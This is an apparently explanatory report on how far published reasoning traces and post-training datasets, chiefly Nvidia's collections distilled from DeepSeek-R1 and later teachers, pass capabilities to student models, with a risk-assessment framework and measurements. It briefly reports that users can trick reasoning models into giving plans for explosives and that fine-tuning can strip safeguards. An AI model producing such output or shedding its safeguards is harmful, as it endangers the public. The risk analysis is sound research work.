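# Published reasoning traces and post-training data: how much capability they spread, and to whom

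## What is being released and what has to be judged

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The model's weights are the learned numbers that determine those probabilities. Developers train the weights in two phases. During pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of raw text. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Since late 2024, developers have also used post-training to make models write out long step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Models that do this are much better at mathematics and programming than models that answer straight away.

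Most arguments about open release concern weights, because whoever has a model's weights can run and alter it. Developers can also publish training data. The chip maker Nvidia has put collections of post-training samples online, free to download. Nvidia counts roughly 30 million samples in one collection alone, and about 1.2 million of those came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with its weights in January 2025. Samples have an effect only once somebody trains a model on them, so their effects are harder to judge than those of a finished model.

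### One sample, and what training does with it

Here is an invented sample in the style of a programming contest.

> *Problem.* A line holds between 2 and 200,000 whole numbers. Print the largest value you can get by taking one number and subtracting another that stands earlier in the line.
>
> *Reasoning trace.* Checking every pair means about 20 billion subtractions, which is too slow. For each number only the smallest earlier one matters, so one pass is enough if I keep the smallest value so far. Try 7, 1, 5, 3: the best is 5 − 1 = 4. Wait, what if the numbers only fall? For 5, 3, 2 the answer should be −1, so the running best can't start at 0. Start it at the second number minus the first.
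>
> *Answer.*
> ```python
> a = list(map(int, input().split()))
> low, best = a[0], a[1] - a[0]
> for x in a[1:]:
>     best = max(best, x - low)
>     low = min(low, x)
> print(best)
> ```

Real traces are far longer. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) let DeepSeek-R1 write up to 16,000 tokens per response. The "wait" is realistic, though. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's own paper on the model, reports that a precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, suddenly began using the word more often during training, when its traces started to go back over earlier steps.

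Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the trace and the answer, token by token. The training program feeds in the problem and the opening of the trace, reads off the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next, and nudges the weights so that this probability rises. It does this at every position in the sample. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia's report on a family of reasoning models that it trained partly in this way, names the quantity that training pushes down: the token-level cross-entropy loss. For one sample it is

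$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *x* is the problem, *y*₁ to *y*_T are the tokens of the trace and the answer, and θ stands for the weights. A token to which the model already gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss. A token at one in a hundred adds about 4.6. So training pushes hardest where the sample departs from what the model would have written anyway, for instance at a "wait" where it would have gone straight on to the code.

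The formula has no term for whether the program works. Training updates the weights in the same way whether a trace ends in a right or a wrong answer, so correctness matters only through someone's choice of samples. The formula also includes nothing from the model that wrote the sample except the text, so anyone who has downloaded the file can train on it without having that model's weights or paying to query it.

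Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently. The model makes its own attempts, a checker or a second model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. This is how DeepSeek got the reasoning in the first place. In the method that *DeepSeek-R1* sets out, the model writes 16 attempts at each question, and a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against test cases. Each attempt then counts for or against itself according to how it did within its group:

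$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt then gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the model's weights are adjusted accordingly. The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or over five million attempts. DeepSeek-R1 came out of a longer pipeline that alternated SFT and RL. Someone who trains on its published traces can start from the results of that search without repeating it.

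Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In an older and narrower sense, the student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities at each token, which requires a running copy of the teacher. Published traces contain only text, so they don't allow this. The base model is the model someone starts from, before any training on the dataset. Many papers use that term only for a model fresh from pre-training, but in this report a base model may already have had a good deal of post-training.

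### The worry about published traces

OpenCodeReasoning, a dataset that Ahmad and colleagues built at Nvidia, illustrates the worry. They had DeepSeek-R1 write many solutions to each of 28,904 contest problems and kept 736,712 Python samples. They then trained models from the open Qwen2.5 family on these samples, using SFT and no RL. The largest student, with 32 billion weights, solved 61.8% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 65.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

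If a student model can come that close to its teacher by copying text, then publishing the text may spread an ability much as publishing the teacher's weights would. This is called capability diffusion, which means that an ability reaches people who could not have built it themselves at that time. A developer could guard its model's weights carefully and still spread much of the model's ability by publishing a dataset, and a rule that applies only to weights would not cover that dataset.

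There are reasons to be cautious about this inference. LiveCodeBench problems are the same kind as those in the training data, so a high score is weak evidence about anything else DeepSeek-R1 can do. The student also already had abilities from pre-training. And *Llama-Nemotron* reports that Nvidia's largest model in that family approached DeepSeek-R1 with SFT alone but exceeded it only after large-scale RL.

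Whether diffusion is bad is a separate question. Ahmad and colleagues published their data because they thought much of the progress in distilling reasoning models relied on proprietary datasets or was reported in too little detail to reproduce. The DeepSeek team said it released small distilled models to give more people access while using less energy. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the team's work, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also warn that users can trick the model into producing dangerous output, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They add that further fine-tuning of a public model could undo its safeguards. These warnings are about releasing weights, and an assessor has to find out how far they also apply to releasing data.

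Developers sometimes release a model's weights without its training data. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) sorts its rival models by whether their weights and data are public. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 has public weights but private training data, while Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, distilled from the same version, has public weights and data.

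### The questions, in order

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed a template for this kind of assessment as part of the debate over open weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps: specify the threat, analyse the risk that exists without open models, analyse the existing defences, give evidence of the extra risk from releasing the weights, judge how hard that extra risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. All six also apply to data, but they presuppose the release of a working model. For a dataset, the assessor must first work out what model somebody could make from it, which brings the number of questions to seven.

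1. What is in the release? This covers the subjects, the model that wrote the samples, whether the traces are there or only the answers, and how the publisher filtered them.
2. How much of the teacher's ability transfers to a student? The measure is the gap recovered: the student's gain over its base model, divided by the teacher's lead over that base model.
3. How does that compare with publishing weights? Someone with the teacher's weights has the whole teacher at once, while someone with the data has to train a model first and may get only part of it.
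4. What does the release add to what people could already do without it?
5. Who can use the data, and at what cost in hardware, money and skill?
6. Is the resulting model hazardous? It might have gained a dangerous ability, or the training might have weakened safeguards that the base model had.
7. What should the publisher put out, given the answers so far and the rules that apply: everything, a part, or nothing?

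The order matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. For example, an assessor has to know what a student model gains from a release before judging what the release adds. An alarming or reassuring answer at one step does not let the assessor skip the rest. The mistakes to watch for come from confusing transfer, added effect and hazard. Transfer is a relation between a teacher, a base model and a student. The added effect is the difference between the world with the release and the world without it. Hazard is the harm a person could do with the student.

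How much ability a dataset transfers is a separate question from how much its release adds to what people could already get. DeepSeek had published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 months before OpenCodeReasoning came out, so anybody with the hardware to run the model could have produced similar traces. However much ability the data transfers, some of it was already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open models, holding that a release adds minimal risk where it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But *Llama-Nemotron* says that running DeepSeek-R1 requires eight Nvidia H200 processors, and a student model with 32 billion weights needs far less. An ability can be public and still be out of most people's reach, so cost has to be judged separately.

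A small added effect does not by itself make a release acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the risk that an open release adds compared with existing alternatives. It warns that if each release is judged only by whether it is slightly riskier than the one before, many small increases can add up to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted all at once. It recommends setting a tolerable level of risk first and measuring each release against that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm may follow after other people modify what they downloaded.

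The share of the gap between base model and teacher that a student recovers does not show how dangerous the student is. Suppose that on some test of a dangerous skill the base model scores 10, the teacher scores 90, and experts think real danger begins at 30. A student that recovers only a quarter of the gap reaches 30. If instead the base model scores 12 and the teacher 14, a student could recover the whole gap and be no cause for concern. A safety assessor therefore needs the actual scores as well as the percentage. The assessor also needs to know which skill was tested. Contest problems of the kind in OpenCodeReasoning are puzzles with known answers, and solving them is a different skill from breaking into computer systems. Skill at the puzzles might help with breaking into systems, but only a test of the hazardous skill itself can show whether it does.

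Establishing that a release is hazardous does not settle whether to go ahead with it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* applied its framework to two kinds of misuse. It judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for one, where defenders could also use AI, and considerable for the other, where plausible defences looked hard. It also states that the framework is not a complete basis for release decisions, because it does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risk or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. Someone deciding whether to release a dataset has to do both.

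OpenCodeReasoning and its 32-billion-weight student are a useful case for an assessor because the teacher, the source of the problems, the training settings and the scores are all on the record, although the case dates from April 2025, which is old for this field. According to the model card for *OpenCodeReasoning Nemotron 32B*, Nvidia also published a student's weights on 25 April 2025, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. That student started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a base model that had already been through post-training. The assessor therefore has to distinguish three public objects, the teacher's weights, the data and the student's weights. Someone who only wants a model that solves contest problems can download the student without the dataset. The data matters to someone who wants to train a different base model or mix these samples with others.

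## Listing what Nvidia has published

A dataset's name and headline size are little guide to what somebody could train with it, so an assessor starts with an inventory. It should record the subjects, teachers, traces, filtering and number of samples, along with anything the publisher has held back. Without the teacher's name, for instance, nobody can work out how much of the gap was recovered.

Most of the information is in papers about models that Nvidia trained on the data. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenMathReasoning, a dataset they built for a mathematics competition between AI systems. Three papers cover the Nemotron 3 models, from smallest to largest: *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

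All the teacher models in the table below have public weights. QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 models belong to the same Chinese model line as Qwen2.5. GPT-OSS-120B comes from OpenAI, Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI, the GLM models from Z.ai, and the MiniMax models from MiniMax.

| Release | Date | Samples | Main teachers for the traces | Subjects | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathReasoning | 2025 | 3.2M solutions, 1.7M solutions with code execution, 566K selection examples | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, an Nvidia 14B model | Competition mathematics | Moshkov and colleagues |
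| OpenCodeReasoning | April 2025 | 736,712 | DeepSeek-R1 | Programming contests | Ahmad and colleagues |
| Llama-Nemotron set | 2025 | 33.0M, of which 3.9M have traces | DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics, code, science, chat, instruction following, safety | *Llama-Nemotron* |
| Nemotron Post-Training v1 and v2 | 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Nano collections | December 2025 | Over 18M in the model's SFT mix | GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3 models, Kimi K2 | As above, plus formal proofs, software repair and tool use | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
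| Nemotron 3 Super collection | April 2026 | Over 7M in the model's SFT mix | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3 models, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax and GLM models | As above, with far more agent tasks, plus finance and databases | *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| Nemotron-Posttraining-v3 | June 2026 | – | DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B, GLM and MiniMax models | As above, plus chip design and longer web searches | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

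A dash means that the papers in the last column don't give the information. For Nano and Super, the number is the size of the mix Nvidia trained its own model on, and the published files may contain less. *Nemotron 3 Nano* gives the closest clue about v1 and v2. It says that the contest-programming data for the previous model, Nemotron Nano 2, combined the OpenCodeReasoning questions with new answers from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of DeepSeek-R1.

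### Why the headline count misleads

The Llama-Nemotron set is by far the largest in the table, and most of its samples contain no reasoning trace. Nvidia wanted models that turn detailed thinking on or off when instructed, and a model has to learn both behaviours from examples. *Llama-Nemotron* splits the 33,011,757 samples as follows.

| Subject | With trace | Without trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2,225,427 | 19,840,970 |
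| Code | 991,706 | 9,117,177 |
| Science | 708,920 | 0 |
| Chat | 8,574 | 31,218 |
| Instruction following | 56,339 in total, not split | |
| Safety | 31,426 in total, not split | |

The samples with traces add up to 3,934,627, or 12% of the collection. Even if every instruction-following and safety sample had a trace, the share would still round to 12%.

NVIDIA's *Build Custom Reasoning Models with Advanced, Open Post-Training Datasets*, the web page that presents the collection, lists the models that generated the samples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model with only about 7 billion weights, generated 19.8 million of them, or 60% of the total given in the paper. These samples are solutions to about one million distinct problems, so each problem appears about twenty times on average. About one eighth of the 33 million samples contain DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

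The categories on the web page add up to 30.3 million samples, 2.7 million fewer than in the paper. Mathematics accounts for 2,225,427 of the missing samples and code for 496,206. The mathematics figure is exactly the number of mathematics traces in the paper, so the web page apparently describes an earlier edition with no mathematics traces. The 1.2 million samples listed there under DeepSeek-R1, about 4% of that edition, exactly match its number of code, science and chat traces. An assessor who took the teacher counts from the web page and the total from the paper would badly understate how much of the collection is reasoning.

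Counting samples can also err in the other direction, by understating how much of the training data is traces. Traces are much longer than plain answers, and SFT trains on every token. If a trace averaged 8,000 tokens and a plain answer 500, the 12% of samples with traces would hold about two thirds of the tokens. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a first stage of SFT that averages the loss over all output tokens, and a second that gives each conversation equal weight so that long outputs do not dominate. Both sample counts and token counts are therefore useful.

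The rows of the first table also overlap, so adding them together overstates the number of distinct problems. Nvidia built the mathematics part of the Llama-Nemotron set with a version of the OpenMathReasoning pipeline, and the code part with the OpenCodeReasoning pipeline. Later collections reuse the questions with answers from newer models.

### How Nvidia built OpenMathReasoning

The problems come from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website where people discuss competition mathematics. Moshkov and colleagues collected 620,000 discussions, leaving out the middle-school forum because its problems had been too easy to help in early experiments. They used a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to extract 580,000 problems from the opening posts and sort them by type. They dropped multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions and problems that made no sense out of context, which left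 550,000. They then removed problems that closely resembled those in popular benchmarks, and 540,000 remained.

Nearly half of these problems, 260,000, began as requests for a proof. A proof has no final answer that a program can compare with a known one, so the model rewrote each request as a question that needs similar techniques but has a final answer. The model found answers to another 190,000 problems in the forum discussions and found none for the remaining 90,000.

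Next, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B generated up to 32 solutions to each problem, with more attempts at harder problems, producing 5.2 million solutions in total. The team kept only solutions whose final answer matched the expected one, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to judge whether differently written answers were equivalent. This left 3.2 million solutions, made up of 2.7 million of DeepSeek-R1's 4.2 million and about half of QwQ-32B's 1.0 million.

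This filter can keep wrong solutions for most of the problems. The rewritten proofs and the problems without an extracted answer make up 65% of the 540,000, and the team had no answer from the forum to check these against, so they treated the most common answer among the solutions as correct. If 20 of 32 attempts reach the same wrong answer, the filter keeps those 20 and discards any correct ones.

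Some of the text in each sample comes from a model other than the teacher. A reasoning model writes a short summary for the reader after its trace. DeepSeek-R1's summaries sometimes gave only the answer, so Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote new ones for the whole dataset.

The 1.7 million solutions with code execution took more effort. In these, the model writes Python partway through its reasoning, a computer runs it, and the model continues with the result. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did not do this when prompted. The team instead used LIMO-Qwen-32B, which still followed instructions well because its developers had taught it long reasoning with only a small number of samples. It wrote 1.2 million solutions, but in most of them the code was irrelevant or only checked earlier arithmetic, and strict filtering left 15,000.

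The team then trained QwQ-32B on those 15,000, had it write 700,000 more solutions, and kept the 260,000 that used code and reached the right answer. They used these to train their own 14-billion-weight model, which had already been trained on the dataset's ordinary traces. A last round of writing and filtering with that model led to the final 1.7 million. This part of the release therefore has a chain of teachers, the last of which is a student of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, so a gap recovered calculated with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher would mean little here.

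The last component trains a model to choose among solutions. Each example shows 2 to 16 summaries of attempts at one problem, including at least one right and one wrong. QwQ-32B compared the summaries and picked one. Nvidia collected a million of these comparisons and discarded those in which QwQ-32B picked a wrong solution, leaving about 566,000 (the paper also gives 565,000). The comparisons were as long as full solutions, so Nvidia used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to condense them and trained its models on the condensed versions.

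### How Nvidia built OpenCodeReasoning

Ahmad and colleagues built the programming dataset by combining four existing collections of contest problems and removing exact duplicates, which left the 28,904 questions, from ten websites. To check for overlap with benchmarks, they found the benchmark problem most similar to each question and had two language models judge the close pairs. They inspected 90 suspicious cases by hand, found no paraphrases among them, and kept every question.

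DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions in stages. The team began with about 13,000 questions from the CodeContests collection. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded far less often on hard problems than on easy and medium ones, so the team had it write more solutions to about 4,500 hard questions. Then they added the remaining questions. They inserted the marker that opens DeepSeek-R1's thinking at the start of each response to make sure it always produced a trace.

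Codeforces, a Russian programming contest site, accounts for 36% of the questions but 53% of the samples, with about 37 solutions per question. LeetCode, which many programmers use to prepare for job interviews, accounts for just over 1% of the samples.

The team filtered responses by form. Each response had to contain a trace and a separate block of code, the trace could not contain code blocks, and the code had to parse as valid Python. The team also generated 355,792 samples in C++, mainly for experiments on a benchmark that requires that language.

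None of these checks shows that a program solves its problem. Unit tests, which are sample inputs with known outputs, were available for the 445,618 samples based on CodeContests. Only 151,251 of those programs, about a third, passed. Ahmad and colleagues deliberately kept the failures after comparing student models trained with and without them.

"Filtered" means something different in each dataset, and sometimes within one. In the Llama-Nemotron set, Nvidia chose science answers by a vote among DeepSeek-R1's attempts when the right answer was unknown, and used a reward model to choose the best chat responses. *Llama-Nemotron* describes checking the science questions for format and for overlap with benchmarks, but it mentions no screening for hazardous subject matter, although the topics include chemistry and biology. This doesn't show that the samples are dangerous, but an assessor cannot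 assume that Nvidia has checked them for hazardous content.

### The teachers that replaced DeepSeek-R1

Nvidia gradually stopped using DeepSeek-R1 as its main source of reasoning traces. In December 2025, *Nemotron 3 Nano* reported new mathematics and science traces from GPT-OSS-120B, while the contest-programming data still came from DeepSeek-R1-0528. Four months later, according to *Nemotron 3 Super*, Nvidia updated its mathematics, programming, science, translation and customer-service data with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.

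By June 2026 Nvidia was using different teacher models for different subjects. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists 1.8 million mathematics samples with tool use from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.9 million without tools from its variant DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Nvidia chose GPT-OSS-120B for contest programming because it reasons well and at a reasonable length. That model wrote 1.2 million traces in Python, 1.0 million in C++ and 1.3 million in which it ran Python code while reasoning. GLM-5 wrote the chat responses. The mathematics and programming samples total 7.2 million, almost twice as many as all the traces in the older Llama-Nemotron set, although that set has a larger headline total.

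Nvidia still used DeepSeek-R1, along with GPT-OSS-120B, to help generate two specialised datasets. One has about 100,000 samples of code for Nvidia's graphics processors, and Nvidia kept only programs that compiled, gave correct results and ran fastest among the candidates. The other has around 1.2 million samples of RTL, the code engineers use to describe a chip's circuits.

When a student model has several teachers, an assessor has to compare it with a different one in each subject. Changing teachers also introduces new kinds of content to filter out. For the Nano data, Nvidia found that some teachers occasionally wrote traces and answers that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed samples that used phrases such as "our nation" or "our party" in this way, along with traces stuck in repetition.

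The safety data has grown as well. The Llama-Nemotron set contains 31,426 safety samples, and the web page credits the same number to Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, an older open model. The Ultra mix has about 135,000, of which 45,000 are in English and the rest are translations into six languages. The newer samples include a short trace on why a request may be unsafe and what limits apply, followed by an answer based on that reasoning. A model trained only on contest problems would get none of this safety data.

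### Agent tasks and RL environments

The larger change since 2025 is in the kind of task, from contest problems with one question and one answer to tasks for agents. An agent is a model that works in many steps, such as running commands or searching the web, and reads the result of each step before taking the next. Nvidia calls the record of an agent's run a trajectory.

Its growth is easiest to see in the customer-service conversations. *Nemotron 3 Nano* used 15,588 of them in 5 business domains, and *Nemotron 3 Super* used 279,116 in 838 domains. Language models invent the domains, company policies, staff tools and customers. Other models then play the customer, the agent and the software, 16 times for each scenario. Another model judges every conversation, and Nvidia keeps successful ones from scenarios that the agent sometimes but not always gets right. A separate set of 1.5 million trajectories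 covers general tool use, and a language model makes up the tool results there too.

Other agent data comes from working systems. For the Ultra mix, DeepSeek-V3.2 generated about 370,000 conversations by operating a command line, where mistakes produce real error messages. Other models fixed bugs that users had reported in real software projects. Nvidia discarded runs in which the model kept editing and testing without making progress, or changed the code and never tested it. A student model can learn how to phrase a request from a simulated tool, but it needs data from real systems to learn how they fail.

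Nvidia also publishes RL environments, which consist of tasks and a way to score attempts at them. The Nano collection includes 22,000 contest problems with up to 50 tests each, 121,000 mathematics problems and 135,000 science questions. Nvidia trained Super on 21 environments, most of which are public in NeMo Gym, its software for running them. In one of the more elaborate kinds, the model gets a software project with a known bug, writes a fix, and scores 1 if the project's tests pass and 0 if they do not.

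An environment doesn't have to contain a teacher's answers. The student then has no particular teacher to catch up with, so the gap recovered is a poor measure for environments. The two kinds of release overlap, though, because data published for SFT can also be used for RL. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes PivotRL, a method that takes recorded trajectories, picks out the steps where the student is unsure what to do, and rewards the student for acting much as the recorded agent did.

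### Nvidia's reasons, and what it leaves out

Nvidia presents its releases as a contribution to open research. On its web page about the Llama-Nemotron set, Nvidia calls publication a step towards openness and transparency, and says that the data, training method, software and finished weights together let others recreate and improve on its approach. Moshkov and colleagues want to speed up progress in open mathematical reasoning. Nvidia also has an obvious commercial interest, which it does not list among its reasons. It sells the processors on which people train models, and the web page directs readers to its own training software.

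In December 2025 Nvidia promised to continue this practice with a new family of models. Its white paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), announces the release of the weights, software, training recipes and "all data for which we hold redistribution rights". The paper's conclusion promises only "most of the training data". The two statements are consistent if Nvidia lacks the rights to redistribute the rest. But the promise doesn't require Nvidia to publish everything it trained on, and outsiders can't easily check whether Nvidia has kept it, because they would need a list of all the training data and a reason for each omission.

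The Nemotron 3 papers show where omissions are likely. Some of Nano's translation data came from proprietary sources. For Ultra, Nvidia worked with commercial data vendors on search tasks that take 50 to 100 searches each. If Nvidia doesn't release vendor data, others may have no other way to get it. Nvidia also started from OpenResearcher, a public collection of more than 97,000 research trajectories, and used only about 21,700 after removing examples whose sources were not cleared for commercial use. Others can still get the full collection from its original publisher.

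*Nemotron 3 Ultra* also leaves one teacher unnamed. To train a specialist model for office work, such as preparing spreadsheets and reports, Nvidia used trajectories from what the paper calls only "a strong model". If the published files include those trajectories, nobody outside Nvidia can compare a model trained on them with the model that wrote them.

Even a complete release of the training text would not be enough to repeat one stage of Ultra's training. Nvidia trained more than ten specialist models, including one for software engineering and one for web search. Ultra then wrote its own answers, and at every token the training moved its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This is distillation in the older sense, so it needs the specialists themselves. Nvidia lists the weights of the base model, the finished model, a compressed version and a reward model for release,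 but not those of the specialists, so anyone repeating this stage would first have to train their own.

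## Measuring how much of the teacher's ability reaches the student

Once an assessor knows what a dataset contains, the next step is to work out how much a model gains from training on it. As a formula, the gap recovered is

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S - B}{T - B}$$

Here *S*, *B* and *T* are the scores of the student, the base model and the teacher on the same test. A student that scores the same as its base model has recovered 0% of the gap, and one that matches the teacher has recovered 100%.

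Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and called it performance gap recovered. They were studying the opposite situation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, much as people might one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their scale ran from the weak model's score to the strong model's score after training on correct labels. For reasoning traces, the scale runs from the base model's score to the teacher's, and the arithmetic is the same.

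A simpler comparison divides the student's score by the teacher's, but this ratio includes everything the base model could already do before training on the dataset. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5%, which gives a model that only guesses a ratio of 35%. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a Meta model that Nvidia used as a starting point, scores 43.4%, so its ratio is 61% before any training on traces.

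The ratio is still useful when a paper leaves out the base model's score. Both measures start from the student's shortfall, *T* − *S*, and divide it by different amounts:

$$1 - \frac{S}{T} = \frac{T - S}{T} \qquad\qquad 1 - \text{gap recovered} = \frac{T - S}{T - B}$$

If the student scores below the teacher and the base model scores above zero, dividing by *T* − *B* gives the larger result, so the ratio is an upper limit on the gap recovered.

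### Three Llama students after SFT alone

*Llama-Nemotron* is well suited to this calculation because it lists scores for the original Llama models and for Nvidia's students after SFT, before any RL. The students have 8, 49 and 253 billion weights. On GPQA-Diamond, the calculation for the smallest and the largest is

$$\text{8B: } \frac{53.5 - 25.3}{71.5 - 25.3} = \frac{28.2}{46.2} \approx 61\% \qquad\qquad \text{253B: } \frac{66.4 - 43.4}{71.5 - 43.4} = \frac{23.0}{28.1} \approx 82\%$$

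The table gives the same calculation for other tests. It shows each student's score before and after training, with the gap recovered in brackets. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's.

| Test | 8B student | 49B student | 253B student | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 25.3 → 53.5 (61%) | 50.5 → 63.8 (63%) | 43.4 → 66.4 (82%) | 71.5 |
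| AIME 2024 | 10.0 → 62.5 (75%) | 25.8 → 63.3 (69%) | 20.0 → 74.6 (91%) | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 6.7 → 50.0 (68%) | 0.0 → 60.4 (86%) | 70.0 |
| MATH500 | 50.4 → 94.4 (94%) | 73.8 → 93.2 (83%) | 66.2 → 96.6 (98%) | 97.3 |

The dash is there because Nvidia tested the 8B student on only half of the 2025 exam.

A student can recover a larger share of the gap to its teacher while gaining fewer points. The 253B student gained 23.0 points on GPQA-Diamond and the 8B student 28.2, but the 8B student started further behind the teacher. The share also depends on how thoroughly the student is trained. Nvidia was short of time and computing power, so it gave the 49B student a single pass over the data, although smaller trial runs had kept improving for three or four passes. The 8B student made four passes over the reasoning samples in its first stage of training alone. This difference may be why the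 49B student, with six times as many weights, recovered no more of the gap on mathematics than the 8B student did. A low share from one training run therefore doesn't prove that a student can learn little from the data.

The figures for the 253B student are approximate because SFT was not its only training. Nvidia compressed the 405-billion-weight Llama model, then trained the result on 65 billion tokens using the older form of distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, and on another 88 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training. Before SFT began, the model already scored 80.4 on MATH500, compared with 69.6 for the original Llama in the same comparison. At least a third of its rise to 96.6 came before SFT. The 49B student also went through compression and extra distillation. *Llama-Nemotron* describes no such stage for the 8B student, so its 61% is the cleaner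 measurement, although its SFT mix also included samples from teachers other than DeepSeek-R1.

On GPQA-Diamond, most of the gain disappears when the students answer without writing a trace first. The 253B student drops from 66.4 to 46.0, close to the original Llama's score, and the 8B student drops from 53.5 to 33.3. Measuring the gap recovered therefore requires letting the student write at length. Nvidia found that scores rose when it allowed longer responses, because a short limit can cut a trace off before the answer.

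### Harder and broader tests

Ahmad and colleagues break the LiveCodeBench results of their OpenCodeReasoning students down by difficulty, which shows where the students fall behind DeepSeek-R1.

| LiveCodeBench problems | DeepSeek-R1 | 32B student | 14B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 95.4 |
| Medium | 79.8 | 76.2 | 74.4 | 64.0 |
| Hard | 37.4 | 31.5 | 27.6 | 18.0 |
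| All | 65.6 | 61.8 | 59.4 | 51.3 |

The test had 279 problems, and the reported percentages are consistent with a split of 67 easy, 89 medium and 123 hard. Assuming that split, DeepSeek-R1 solved 183 problems and the 32B student solved about 172 on average. Hard problems account for about seven of the eleven-problem difference. The results don't include the base model's score, so we can't calculate how much of the gap between the base model and DeepSeek-R1 was closed by training. We can only calculate the student's score as a share of DeepSeek-R1's, which is 94% overall and 84% on hard problems. The share of the gap closed can't be higher than these figures. The 7B student almost matches DeepSeek-R1 on easy problems but gets less than half its score on hard ones.

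The OpenMathReasoning students show a similar pattern. Moshkov and colleagues tested them on AIME, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), and 975 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions across many fields. These are the scores for written reasoning without running code.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | 32B student | 7B student | 1.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
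| AIME 2025 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 61.2 | 49.5 |
| HMMT 2024–25 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 49.7 | 39.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 10.5 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

The 32B student reaches 97% of DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME and 79% of its score on Humanity's Last Exam. The 1.5B student reaches 77% and 51%. The base models' scores are again missing, so these ratios are upper limits on how much of the teacher's ability reached the students.

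The shortfall seems to depend on how far a test lies from the training data as well as on how hard the test is. HMMT is harder than AIME for every model in the table, yet the 32B student matches its teacher on it. On the CodeContests programming benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 solves only 26.2% of the problems and the 32B student solves 24.6%, which is also 94% of the teacher's score. Both tests closely resemble the training data, whereas Humanity's Last Exam covers a wider range of mathematics than the competition problems in OpenMathReasoning.

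Easy tests also explain part of the pattern. If the teacher scores 98%, a student that learned the basics will score almost as high, and its result won't show what else it failed to learn. This is why the 8B Llama student's recovery of 94% of the teacher's score on MATH500 is less informative than its 61% on GPQA-Diamond.

Some evidence comes from outside Nvidia. In *Closing the Data Loop*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two base models on a range of public datasets with identical settings. One was OpenMathInstruct-2, an older Nvidia collection of ordinary worked solutions. Training on a million samples from it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 80.0 to 91.6 on grade-school arithmetic problems and from 50.2 to 65.9 on MATH500, but its score on the harder AIME 2025 fell from 6.7 to 5.0. Testing only on the easier problems would have suggested that the dataset transfers a lot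 of mathematical ability.

An assessor worried about difficult tasks should therefore look at the hardest part of a test, or at a broader test, and give the average less weight.

### What can go wrong in the measurement

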